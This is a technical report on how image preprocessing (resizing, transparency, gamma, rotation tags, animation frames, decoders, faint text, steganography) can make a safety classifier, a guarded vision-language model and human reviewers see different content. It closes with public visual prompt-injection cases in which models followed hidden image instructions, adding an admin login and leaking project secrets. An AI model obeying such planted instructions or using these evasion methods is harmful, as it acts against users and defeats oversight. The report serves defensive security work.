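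Lohn's experiment comes closest to the case of a safety classifier and a guarded model. He combined 1,000 ImageNet photographs in pairs, so that one filled a file of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and the other would appear when TensorFlow's default method shrank the file to 299 by 299. He gave the files to two classifiers, InceptionV3, which takes images of 299 by 299, and VGG16, which takes images of 224 by 224. The table shows how often each classifier's top prediction matched the large picture or the embedded one.

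| Files and resizing method | InceptionV3: large picture | InceptionV3: embedded picture | VGG16: large picture | VGG16: embedded picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files, default method | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Combined files, default method | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary files, anti-aliasing on | 85.0% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| Combined files, anti-aliasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

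Nothing was embedded in the ordinary files, so the figures of 0.1% and 0.2% in those rows are the rate of lucky guesses.

With the default method, InceptionV3 identified the embedded pictures about as reliably as it identified ordinary photographs, but VGG16 never identified them. If VGG16 had been the safety classifier and InceptionV3 the guarded model, the classifier could not have blocked the embedded content that reached the model. VGG16's accuracy on the large pictures fell by more than half because scattered pixels of the embedded picture got into its downscaled copy. An operator who checked only whether the classifier found a violation would miss this sign of trouble.

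Anti-aliasing, which widens the filter, restored most of the accuracy on the large pictures and reduced recognition of the embedded ones to chance. Unlike Quiring and colleagues, Lohn did not try to adapt the files to the wider filter, so his near-perfect result applies only to the one method he tested. He said Pillow is resistant because it shrinks images in several steps, but the code that Quiring and colleagues examined suggests that its wide filters are the reason.

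### When resizing makes a model's own weakness worse

All these experiments replaced one recognisable picture with another. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead combined image scaling with adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that cause a model to misclassify them even though a person still recognises the subject. They asked whether a narrow resampling filter makes such changes easier to hide.

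One experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels. OpenCV's bilinear filter shrank them by a factor of 3 in each dimension, to the classifier's input size of 224 by 224. The attacker could see only the classifier's final label. With 10,000 queries and the same limit on the size of the changes to the image, an attack on the classifier alone succeeded for 33% of images, and one that also exploited the resizing succeeded for 74%. After 20,000 queries, the rates were 53% and 90%. On 100 images sent to Tencent's commercial service, with 3,000 queries each and a looser limit on the changes, exploiting the resizing raised the success rate from 22% to 52%.

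Gao and colleagues tested five defences. Four of them, three detectors and a filter that takes the median of nearby pixels, still left the attacker better off than with the classifier alone. Only a filter that picks nearby pixels at random removed that advantage. The median filter had worked well in 2020 against attacks that replaced a whole picture, which required large changes to pixels. Gao and colleagues' attack needed only smaller changes.

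In these cases, a person may see the same subject in the full-size image and the shrunken one. This is not a view mismatch as defined here, and a test that compares what the two versions appear to show would pass the image. Such a test can find substituted pictures and lost detail, but it cannot show that a classifier is robust.

### What has changed since

Older versions of torchvision, PyTorch's image package, applied anti-aliasing to images in Pillow's format but not to tensors, so the same resize command could give different results for the same image. According to PyTorch's documentation, version 0.17 turned anti-aliasing on by default for both formats when using bilinear or bicubic resizing. The setting has no effect on nearest-neighbour resizing.

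In OpenCV 5.0, the version Shocher audited, the bicubic and Lanczos filters still have fixed widths, so developers who want area averaging have to select it themselves.

Open VLMs mostly use the safer image libraries. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that the models they audited process images with Pillow or torchvision, not OpenCV or TensorFlow. But an upload service or thumbnail program built on OpenCV can still create aliasing before the image reaches the model, even if the model's own preprocessing is careful.

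Models also accept larger images than they did in 2019, which lowers the ratio. Under Anthropic's published rule, the phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels is reduced to a width of about 2,212 pixels for a high-resolution Claude model. That is a ratio of 1.8, at which even a fixed bilinear filter would skip no pixels. For a 224-pixel classifier that checks the same photo, the ratio is still 13.5, so the classifier is now often the component most exposed to the old problem. However, the sender chooses the size of the file, so the ratio for the guarded model can be higher than it is for ordinary photos unless the upload service limits the size.

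Recent evidence supports the view that strong shrinking is the main danger. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested text that VLMs can read only after the image is shrunk. Its average success rate fell from 17.7% when images were shrunk to 128 pixels to 5.6% at 336 pixels.

### Detail that vanishes

Averaging protects against false content because every pixel contributes to the result, but it also discards detail. For example, two pixels with the values 100 and 100 have an average of 100, and so do two pixels with the values 110 and 90. The first pair is flat grey and the second contains an edge, but after averaging, both become the same single pixel, and no later step can recover which pair it came from.

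Shrinking a picture loses information because the result has fewer numbers than the original. At a ratio of 2, one new pixel replaces four, and many different groups of four give the same result. Most of what disappears is noise or texture that nobody would miss. Thin lines and small letters are more likely to matter. A black line one pixel wide has a value of 0 on a white page of 255. Averaging at a ratio of 4 turns it into a light grey line with a value of 191, and at 13.5 the value is about 236, which is hard to distinguish from the page. Nearest-neighbour at 13.5 would keep the line fully black about 7% of the time, depending on where it falls, and otherwise delete it.

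The faint line leaves some trace in the tensor, which a sufficiently sensitive model could in principle use. But Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question and produce identical tensors, so no trace of the difference remains. They call a pair a certified interface alias once the digital fingerprints of everything the preprocessing software produces for the two images match exactly.

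The limit of 50% accuracy on such a pair follows from their central theorem, which assumes that the model receives the image only through this data and that the question and settings are the same. Identical inputs then give identical probabilities. If the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is right with probability p on one image and 1 − p on the other, and the average is

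(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever p may be. Further reasoning, or a vote over several answers, can change p but not the average. The argument fails if the system makes a new, sharper crop from the original file, or if the model has a second route to the full-size image, because then new information arrives.

If the two tensors differ by even one value, some model could tell the images apart, even if today's models do so poorly. Proving that a detail was lost therefore requires the tensors to be exactly equal, and a high similarity score is not enough.

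Such pairs have been made for real models: 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20 for VisualPRM-8B. All 45 matched exactly, and none of the 147 control attempts did. Some controls used similar changes that the resize should preserve, and others skipped the shrinking. VisualPRM was the hardest case because its software sends nine tiles and a thumbnail of the whole picture, and the detail had to disappear from all ten, so sending several copies of an image does not guarantee that a detail survives in one of them.

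They also examined 20 resize configurations, each consisting of a model's bicubic resize at a stated input and output size. Their method could produce matching pairs in 17 of them, all with whole-number ratios of 2, 3, 4 or 6. It could not do so in the other three, which had ratios of 1.5 or 2.5, because cancelling the difference exactly would have required pixel values to differ by more than 255, the maximum in an ordinary 8-bit image. Four of the 20 configurations used sizes other than the model's defaults, so those results do not describe the model as people normally run it. The three failures also do not rule out matching pairs, since rounding can still make two particular images come out the same.

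Changing the filter does not remove the effect. With Lanczos, it was impossible at downscaling ratios of 2 and 3 but possible at 6 and 8. With area averaging, the recommended protection against hidden pictures, it was possible at every ratio for which the researchers could reproduce the library's arithmetic exactly. A wide filter helps with false content, but keeping detail that would otherwise be lost requires a larger image or a crop.

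A pair also matches only under certain filters. The pairs made for Pillow's bicubic filter also matched under its bilinear filter but not under Lanczos. If a safety classifier and the model it guards use different filters, their copies of the same file can therefore lose different details, even at the same output size. This is harmful when the classifier's copy loses something that the model's copy keeps.

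Such pairs are hard to make from existing pictures. The researchers tried 200 benchmark images, but none had an original size that gave a whole-number ratio, so they resized all of them to create one. Of the resized images, 48 yielded an exact match, and only eight had added marks that were clearly legible at full size. Saving a file as a JPEG before it reaches the model can also break the match. Exact matches would also be a poor guide to everyday errors, because a detail can become useless to a model long before every trace of it is gone.

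A model's output does not reliably show when something is missing. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether a score computed from the tensor could be used to decide when to examine an image further. On 1,280 ordinary test items, no such score did better than accepting the model's existing answer. On 80 matching pairs, a rule based on the model's confidence always led to further examination of the same tensor, which could not help. A fresh crop from the original could have helped, but the one they tested raised accuracy on 13 of the 80 pairs, made no difference on 60 and lowered it on seven. That crop always covered the centre of the image, whatever the question, so a crop of the relevant part might do better.

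## How transparency, colour data and thumbnails change the picture

Two programs can produce different pictures from the same file even when neither shrinks it. Besides a grid of colours, a file may record each pixel's transparency, how bright the stored colours should look, which way up a photo goes and any further frames. Programs differ in how much of this information they use.

### Transparency

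In an image with an alpha channel, each pixel has a value α between 0 (fully transparent) and 1 (fully opaque). A program that displays the image blends each pixel with whatever lies behind it:

shown colour = α × pixel + (1 − α) × background.

A black pixel (stored value 0) with α = 0.5 appears mid-grey (127.5) on a white page (255) and black on a black page. Software that drops the alpha channel keeps the stored value, so the pixel is black whatever the page colour.

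The file does not determine which background is right. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025), the current standard for PNG files, lets a file suggest a background colour but advises browsers to use their own. For a program with no other basis for choosing, it suggests a medium grey, against which both black and white lettering stay legible. Programs can also blend the image with the background in different ways. The standard recommends blending amounts of light, which are not proportional to the stored numbers. This gives a half-transparent black pixel on a white page a value of about 188. But the standard also accepts the simpler method of blending the stored numbers directly, which gives 128, so two programs can show different greys even against the same background.

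The letters in an ordinary company logo can disappear if software ignores transparency. This happens when the letters are black and the transparent pixels around them are also stored as black.

| Viewer | What appears |
|---|---|
| Web page with a white background | Black letters on white |
| Web page in dark mode, with a black background | Solid black |
| Program that fills transparent areas with medium grey | Black letters on grey |
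| Software that drops the alpha channel | Solid black |

A human reviewer whose tool has a dark theme would see nothing in this file, but a customer could easily read it on a white page.

An upload service often replaces transparency with a background colour before later software receives the image. Adobe's *Can Dynamic Media serve images with a transparent background?* explains that the company's image service sends JPEGs by default. JPEG doesn't support transparency, so a transparent PNG comes back with a white background. Some web tools fill transparent areas with black when they make placeholder images.

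### AlphaDog and what followed

The tests of 6,500 images on 100 AI models mentioned earlier come from AlphaDog, a study by Guenevere Chen and Qi Xia. UTSA announced it in October 2024, ahead of the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. The blending formula limits how far the picture people see can differ from the one a model receives. Each pixel has a single α for all three colours, so on a white, grey or black page, blending can make a colour paler or darker but cannot turn red into green. This leaves much more room to substitute one picture for another in greyscale images, such as the X-ray in the study's demonstration, than in colourful photographs.

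*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in video. In every test of five object detectors, a VLM and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model responded to the video that people would not see. The combined videos were greyscale too. Common formats such as MP4 cannot store transparency, so a service that converts every upload to MP4 would discard the alpha channel, and people would then see what the model receives. Both studies are laboratory demonstrations, not evidence that anyone has used the method against a real service.

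Some companies drop the alpha channel on purpose. According to Sightengine's *FAQ / Image Moderation*, most of its moderation models do so to find offending content that high transparency makes hard to see. This is a sensible precaution if the guarded model also drops the channel. However, it fails on files like the logo, where the letters exist only as a difference in transparency and dropping the channel leaves a black rectangle. A classifier that instead blends the image with a background misses whatever lies in the transparent areas. The safe choice is to treat transparency exactly as the guarded model's software does and, where people will also see the image, to check a blended copy.

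Matching the model's software includes matching how it handles transparency. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, blends transparent images with white by default, but an operator can choose another colour or keep the alpha channel, and a single request can override some of these settings. PNG files can also record transparency more compactly, by marking particular colours as transparent instead of adding a full alpha channel. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026), a security notice from June, reports that vLLM handled full alpha channels correctly but lost this compact form of transparency, so elements a person could barely see became solid in the model's copy. A test that used only PNGs with full alpha channels would have missed the bug.

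The notice covers versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 and rates the problem as medium severity, at 4.8 out of 10. Developers have merged a fix into the public code, but GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) still listed no solution for users in mid-July. Engineers should therefore not assume that a merged fix has reached the running system.

### Colour and brightness

A curve, usually summarised by a value called gamma, relates the numbers in an image file to amounts of light. A PNG file can include its gamma value or a fuller colour profile. Adler and colleagues note that software without colour support typically ignores this information.

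If a file has a tag marking its values as directly proportional to light, a program that applies the tag will brighten a stored value of 128 to about 186 for an ordinary screen. A program that ignores the tag passes on 128, so a model that gets its images from this program receives a darker picture than a person using the first program sees. The shapes are the same in both, and the difference is harmless for most photographs. It matters most in shadows, where details visible in one version may be almost black in the other.

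Browsers have also differed in this way. Microsoft's *2.1.2 [PNG:2003] Section 4.6, Additional information* states that the company's older browser corrected for a display gamma of about 1.9 instead of the correct 2.2, and did not support the tag for sRGB, the web's standard colour space.

A bug report, *PNG loader ignores gamma info* (Katafiasz, 2005), contains a small trace of real misuse. Katafiasz complained that an image loader for the GNOME desktop always used a fixed gamma. The test case was a pair of images that differed only in their gamma value, and it came from a prank picture with very explicit content. One prank from before AI moderation is little evidence of present risk, but it shows that people outside research laboratories have known about the effect for two decades.

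High-dynamic-range (HDR) images, which record a wider span of brightness than ordinary images, can also look different in different software. The 2025 PNG standard allows two HDR brightness curves. Software that reads such a file as an ordinary image applies the wrong curve and will often produce a flat, dull picture, while a person with a suitable screen sees bright highlights and clear shadows. Some phones instead save an ordinary picture with extra data for HDR screens, and a model will probably receive only the ordinary picture. Published tests of safety classifiers on HDR files are hard to find, so the size of the problem is unknown.

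### Rotation tags

The rotation tag is the best measured of these features. *Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026) examined five models that reconstruct a 3D scene from a set of photos. The official software for four of them ignored the tag, so even a correctly tagged portrait photo could reach those models sideways.

Real collections commonly include photos stored sideways with an orientation tag. In one archive of holiday photographs, 40 of the 155 pictures that display as portraits were stored this way. The tag can also be wrong. A widely used benchmark contains 34 sideways photos that the camera had tagged as upright, so a person opening the original files sees them sideways too. In the holiday collection, one photo out of 812 was stored upright but would turn sideways if software applied its tag.

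Shi and Gong then turned three photos in each set of twelve sideways and measured how accurately the models worked out the camera positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model's score fell by 0.36 from 0.88, while the most robust model's fell by 0.03. The models' confidence did not reliably show which photos were rotated. In the worst-affected model, a rotated photo received a lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. A safety classifier does a different job, so its losses could be larger or smaller. But the cause is in the software that loads the images, and the vLLM notice reports the same omission in software that serves VLMs.

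The obvious fix is to apply the orientation tag, but this can expose a second problem. Once the sideways photos were upright, the sets mixed portrait and landscape images, and most of the official loaders cropped or stretched them to the same shape. One model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.66 as a result. Shi and Gong recommend padding the images instead.

For photos without a reliable tag, they tested software that works out the orientation from the picture. Two programs corrected at least 95% of the rotated photos but also turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones, which made results worse on sets with no rotated photos. A third program, which estimates the direction of gravity, left every upright photo unchanged and corrected 97% of the photos they had turned sideways, but only 15% of the upside-down ones. The third program is the safer choice for a service where most uploads are already upright,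 combined with a separate check for upside-down photos.

### Animation

Claude receives only the first frame of an animation. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* states that the company's Vision service also reads only the first frame of an animated GIF. That service includes SafeSearch, which rates how likely an image is to contain adult or violent material, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. A SafeSearch rating of a GIF therefore applies only to its first frame.

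Microsoft's equivalent, the Azure Content Safety API, may have the same limit. Matt C (2025) reported in a Microsoft support forum post, *How are animated GIFs handled by the Azure Content Safety API?*, that only the first frame seemed to affect the score. This was one customer's test, and Microsoft had not confirmed the result on the forum.

Whether the limit matters depends on who else receives the file. If the classifier guards Claude, it has checked the frame that Claude will use. On a public website, though, visitors can also see the later frames, which the classifier hasn't checked. Sightengine's *How do you process GIF images with multiple frames (animated GIFs)?* describes the alternative of analysing the whole sequence and charging for the extra work, with an exception for some very long GIFs.

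An animated PNG also contains one still image for programs that cannot play animations, and the standard does not require that image to appear in the animation. A viewer that plays the file might therefore never show the still image that a model reads, and a rule to "check every frame" could miss it.

### Files that decoders read differently

All these mismatches come from optional data that some software ignores, but in 2021 the programmer David Buchanan found that the main picture in a PNG could also depend on the decoder. Bram.us' *Here's a PNG that will show a different image in Apple Software* (2021) shows one file that displayed "HELLO APPLE" in Safari and "HELLO WORLD" in Chrome. Safari uses the operating system's decoder, so the fault affected every browser on Apple's phones as well as Safari on its computers.

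Hackaday's *Parsing PNGs Differently* (2022) explains that the difference arose because Apple's decoder could process separate parts of a picture at the same time to save time, although the compression method assumes that software reads the data in order. For certain files, this produced a different picture from reading the data in order. Buchanan also found a case in which desktop Safari produced a slightly different picture each time it decoded the file. The PNG standard requires decoders to treat the image data as one continuous stream, so Apple's decoder was at fault. Even so, an operator whose classifier ran on a Linux server could have checked a different picture from the one its iPhone users saw.

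Apple appears to have fixed the fault, according to Buchanan. The episode was a demonstration, and the coverage describes a possible security risk but no attack. Gizmodo embedded the pictures in an article and found that its publishing system had altered the files enough to destroy the effect. Saving a picture again from its decoded pixels leaves later software with only one version to read, which is one reason to convert every upload to a standard image.

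Ordinary differences between decoders are far smaller, such as the slight colour changes that *SysNoise* measured. Engineers may still switch decoders for speed without checking whether the pixels change. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) compares the speed of 12 decoders on four processors. A team that switches decoders because of such a ranking still needs to compare the decoded images.

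### Thumbnails and previews

A thumbnail can differ from the full image in content as well as size. From 2018, Twitter cropped photos in its feed with a model trained on records of where people look. The model scored every region of a photo, and the software centred the crop on the point with the highest score. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes a 16:9 preview and notes that users unaware of the cropping might take the preview for the whole picture. A portrait phone photo of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels would lose 58% of its area in such a crop.

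In 2020 Twitter users complained that the site's image crops favoured white people over Black people and focused on women's bodies. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the company's own tests, in which the model chose between paired pictures of different people. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. Twitter found a difference of 4% from that standard in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. It did not find that the model systematically cropped to bodies. About three in every 100 images per group were cropped away from the head, often to something like the number on a sports shirt. Only the top-scoring point counted, so a tiny difference in score could decide which of two people appeared.

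Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. It began showing photos with standard proportions in full and gave users an accurate preview before they posted. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* examines automatic cropping systems from Google and Apple as well as Twitter's.

Cropped previews can mislead moderation when a reviewer judges the crop but someone else receives the whole photo. A reviewer working through a page of previews may approve a picture because the offending part lies outside the crop. A crop can also remove the context that makes a picture innocent, and a classifier that received the full image could not tell that this had happened.

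Transparency can also make a preview look different from the full view. Yi and colleagues found that Apple's Photos app on the iPhone showed video thumbnails on a grey background but full-size video on white, while Vimeo's player used white for thumbnails and black for playback. A partly transparent video could therefore look different before and after a user pressed play.

Many cameras also store a small preview inside the photo file so that other software can show it quickly. If an editing program crops or changes the main photo without replacing this preview, a file browser that uses the preview shows the earlier version, while a model that decodes the main image receives the edited one. It is unclear how often this affects moderation, because published measurements are lacking.

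### Hash matching and human review

Many platforms use perceptual hashes to compare uploads with a list of known prohibited images. These hashes are short codes designed so that similar pictures get similar codes. Most methods first reduce the picture to a small, simplified copy, which keeps the code stable when someone compresses the file but discards fine detail. A match is therefore good evidence that two pictures look alike overall, but any small text in them may still differ.

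*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested three well-known methods, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. All three tolerated compression, but none reliably tolerated rotation or image filters. The paper reports that they generally tolerate resizing too, but it also lists resizing among PhotoDNA's weaknesses. Earlier studies it cites found that cropping could cause problems.

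Because of these weaknesses, the mismatches above also affect hash matching. If one program applies the rotation tag and another ignores it, the same photo can produce two different hashes. A hash of an automatic crop may not match the full picture, and a transparent image may have one hash on a white background and another on a black one. This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the system. The operator should find out what kind of copy the hashes on its comparison list were made from, and make its own hashes from the same kind.

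Human reviewers, like the hashes, can miss things when they work from a small copy of an image. In a 300-pixel thumbnail of the 6,000 by 6,000 pixel picture used earlier to compare models, the 40-pixel-high letters would be only 2 pixels high, too small for any reviewer to read. If reviewers' decisions serve as the correct answers for testing a classifier, the test will count the classifier as wrong whenever it rightly flags text that the reviewers never saw. Public evidence is also scarce on how often reviewers work from small copies, so each team has to check its own review tool.

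### Signs of each fault

An engineer who can save the copies that two components receive will usually recognise the fault from how they differ.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| One component drops transparency | Solid areas, odd colours or a second picture where the other copy shows only background |
| Components use different backgrounds | The copies differ only where the file is partly or fully transparent |
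| One component ignores gamma or a colour profile | The whole picture is lighter, darker or tinted, but every shape is in the same place |
| One component ignores HDR data | A flat, dull copy, with the greatest differences in highlights and shadows |
| One component ignores the rotation tag | Very low similarity that becomes high after a quarter or half turn; width and height may be swapped |
| A component reads only one frame | The file contains several frames, but changing the later ones never changes the result |
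| Decoders disagree about the main picture | Large differences at full size, before any resizing, that disappear when both components start from a newly saved copy |
| A preview is cropped | A different shape, with objects missing at the edges |
| An embedded preview is out of date | The preview has a different shape or different content from the decoded photo |
| Hashes come from different copies | A known image fails to match until someone turns it upright, restores the full frame or uses the same background |

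## Content too faint for a person to notice

A model may read something that a person overlooks, even when both see the same version of the image. Reports of "invisible" instructions in images often confuse low-contrast text with steganography. Low-contrast text is lettering in nearly the same colour as its background. The letters are part of the picture, and a VLM may read them like any other text. Steganography hides data in an image so that nobody notices it, for example in the last binary digit of each colour value. That data forms no letters, and a VLM does not normally decode it without a tool.

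### How faint text looks to a person and to a model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, measures the contrast between text and its background as

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05).

L1 and L2 are the relative luminances of the two colours, with L1 for the lighter one. Relative luminance is the amount of light a colour gives off, from 0 for black to 1 for white. For a grey with the stored value v, it is

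L = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4,

although the very darkest greys follow a simpler rule. Light grey text with a value of 245 has a luminance of about 0.913. On a white page, the ratio is 1.05 / 0.963, or about 1.09 to 1. W3C's recommended minimum for text of normal size is 4.5 to 1.

| Text and background | Contrast ratio | Difference in the tensor, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey 118 on white | 4.54 | 0.537 |
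| Grey 200 on white | 1.67 | 0.216 |
| Grey 245 on white | 1.09 | 0.039 |
| Grey 10 on black | 1.06 | 0.039 |

The contrast formula describes people looking at screens. The added 0.05 represents typical viewing flare, the stray light that washes out a display (W3C, 2007). A model receives the pixel values directly, without glare or a dim screen, so a difference of 0.039 is small but the same every time.

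The minimum of 4.5 to 1 is also well above the point at which text disappears. W3C's *Contrast (Enhanced)* derives it by taking an older standard's minimum of 3 to 1 for people with normal sight and multiplying it by 1.5 to allow for the contrast sensitivity that people with 20/40 vision typically lose. Security reports often call text "invisible" when it is only easy to overlook. People may well make out large letters at 1.09 to 1 if they look closely at a good screen, but probably not if they glance at a phone outdoors.

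The contrast ratio compares brightness, not hue. Two colours of equal brightness have a ratio of 1 to 1 even if one is blue and the other yellow, so an engineer cannot use the ratio alone to decide what a person would miss.

### Where people and models stop reading

It is hard to find published tests in which people and current VLMs read the same text at decreasing contrast. The closest studies measure something slightly different.

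Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of human vision. They showed eight open models patches of noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether the image contained a pattern. Each model's threshold was the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time. They repeated this for patterns from coarse to fine and compared the resulting curves with one for human vision.

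No model matched the human curve in both shape and scale. The correlation in shape ranged from 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so a larger model is not necessarily closer to human vision. Some models were more sensitive than people to fine patterns, but where models were less sensitive, it was mostly to coarse ones. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the same weakness in many image models in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…*, and suggest that the models may have learned in training to ignore gradual changes in lighting.

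These results don't give a contrast limit for reading. Recognising a word requires more than detecting that a patch is uneven, and the thresholds changed when the researchers reworded the question. A yes-or-no question also makes it hard to distinguish sensitivity from a tendency to answer "yes".

Two studies from October 2026 did test reading. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that VLMs begin to struggle when letters are about 20 pixels high in everyday scenes and about 5 pixels high in clean digital text. The second figure matches the earlier estimate that a capital E needs five rows of pixels, but both are limits on size, not contrast. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) sorted lines from old manuscripts, many in the Native American language Lakota, by Weber contrast, the difference in luminance divided by the luminance of the background. The lowest group included everything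 up to 0.58. The light grey text in the example above has a Weber contrast of 0.087, so the results for that group give little idea of how well a model would read it. Overall error was also lower in the fainter groups because they contained more English.

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much fainter text, but on GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. It measured how often the model obeyed an instruction in a photograph. With conspicuous lettering, the rate was between 73% and 100%, depending on the wording. In one low-contrast arrangement, the rate for text lighter than its surroundings was 19% at the largest difference in brightness and 0% at the smallest. The most effective low-contrast arrangement reached 64%. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* also found that larger and more opaque text generally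 had a stronger effect. A failure may mean that the model could not read the text, or that it read the text and ignored it. The figures therefore don't show how faint text must be before the model cannot read it, and a newer model may have a different limit.

A team that needs a threshold for its own system has to measure one, with harmless words and the exact model it uses.

### Data hidden in pixel values

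A colour value of 200 is 11001000 in binary, and 201 is 11001001. Nobody can see the difference, but a sender and a receiver can agree that the last digits carry a message. The receiver needs to know which values to read, in what order, and how to turn the digits back into letters or a picture.

A VLM doesn't have the sender's private code. Developers train it to connect patches of an image with words, which doesn't require it to learn such a code. Faint text is different because its letters have the shapes the model learned to recognise, only with less contrast.

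A language model can act on a request hidden in an image without seeing it, if software decodes the message for it. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which a language model recovered harmful requests from innocent-looking images and acted on them. *Odysseus* (2025) describes an attack of this type in which the system calls a function that contains the decoder, so the model's own vision plays no part in reading the message.

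The person who supplies such a decoder is usually trying to bypass the safety rules, so this differs from an attack on an unsuspecting user. It still leaves a gap, because the safety classifier checks a harmless picture while the guarded model receives the decoded request as text from a tool. Checking the tool's output before the model receives it could close that gap, but a stricter image classifier would not.

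Adversarial examples, the small calculated changes described earlier, can steer a model without a decoder, but they contain no message that anyone could extract.

### What resizing and compression destroy

The effect of shrinking on faint text depends on how thick its strokes are. If a line one pixel wide has a value of 245 on a white page of 255, area averaging at a scale ratio of 4 raises its value to 252.5. At 13.5, the ratio for shrinking a phone photo to fit a 224-pixel classifier, the value is about 254.3, which rounds to 254. Above a ratio of 20, it rounds to 255 and the line disappears.

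By contrast, when an image is shrunk by a ratio of 13.5, a stroke 30 pixels wide fully covers at least one column of new pixels, which keeps the value 245. Large faint letters can therefore reach even a classifier that takes small images, while small faint letters may reach only a guarded model that accepts bigger ones.

Data hidden in the lowest digits of pixel values is far more fragile. Any filter that averages neighbouring pixels replaces their values, including the digits that held the data. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies some values exactly, but halving the width and height discards three-quarters of them, which ruins a simple message.

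JPEG has a similar effect without changing the size. It rounds the strength of each wave pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At Pillow's default quality of 75, the steps for brightness range from 5 to 61. Random changes to the last digits typically shift a pattern's strength by less than 1, so rounding removes nearly all trace of them. A faint stroke ten levels darker than the page can shift several patterns by 10 or more, and JPEG keeps a rough version of it. A service that saves every upload as a JPEG therefore removes the simplest hidden data but may leave faint text almost intact.

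More elaborate steganography can survive compression. Sun and colleagues compared seven methods for hiding pictures and five for hiding text, and sent some of the results through social media platforms. The hidden content was recoverable after light compression, but aggressive compression could destroy it. When the researchers simulated a platform's processing while training the hiding method, some of the content survived aggressive compression too. Small errors damaged hidden text more than hidden pictures, because a single wrong digit can change a letter, whereas a picture with a few wrong pixels is still recognisable. The right decoder can recover content that survives, but that doesn't mean a VLM can read it.

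They also tested eight detectors, which took milliseconds per check. The detectors were almost perfect on the kinds of images and hiding methods used in their training, but did much worse on unfamiliar images or methods. An operator cannot know which method a stranger will use, so a high score on a detector's own benchmark is weak evidence that it will work on real uploads.

A platform where people exchange original files has much more reason to look for such content than an assistant that shrinks each photo and has no decoding tools. Sun and colleagues cite malware that collects commands from pictures posted on Twitter and employees who smuggle out documents inside ordinary photographs.

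### What the public disclosures found

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, is the first-hand account of the Brave tests mentioned earlier. Perplexity's Comet browser lets a user screenshot a web page and ask questions about it. In October 2025, the researchers showed that Comet could treat faint coloured text in a screenshot as commands, including commands to use its browser tools. The text was hidden by its low contrast with the background rather than by steganography.

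Chaikin and Sahib suspected that separate text-recognition software had extracted the words, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they were right, the test showed how sensitive that software is, not how sensitive the model behind it is. They also tested another AI browser, Fellou, which partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible text on a page that the user had only asked it to open.

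Brave's researchers reported the Fellou problem on 20 August. They reported the Comet problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Their timeline shows no reply from either company. Brave makes a competing browser. Its report describes working demonstrations but gives no success rates.

In July 2026, DeepKeep, which sells AI security, announced a technique it calls InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports the announcement, and *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) summarises DeepKeep's blog post in Russian. The company tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, all older than the models OpenAI and Anthropic now offer. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website. An image in the project's files contained other instructions, and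 the model also added a login system with an administrator account.

DeepKeep used two kinds of image. The first contained white or nearly white text on a white background. If the text and background were exactly the same white, the pixels would be identical and a model would have nothing to read, so the examples that worked must have had some contrast. The second contained distorted text that got past text-recognition filters. Distorted text isn't necessarily faint, and a person who opened the image might read it easily. In that case, the mismatch was between the filter and the guarded model.

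According to Antipov, all four models followed the commands in both kinds of image, though they would have refused them in ordinary text. Davison reports that success rates varied between models but gives no figures. DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither article includes a response from them.

The third disclosure, Ghostcommit, came from the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City on 11 July 2026. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga and reports that they examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 active public software projects. In their demonstration, a proposed change included a PNG with instructions for AI coding assistants. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked a project's secrets in the coding tools Cursor and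 Antigravity, but that Anthropic's Claude Code refused with every model the group tested, including Sonnet. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, reports no reply from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

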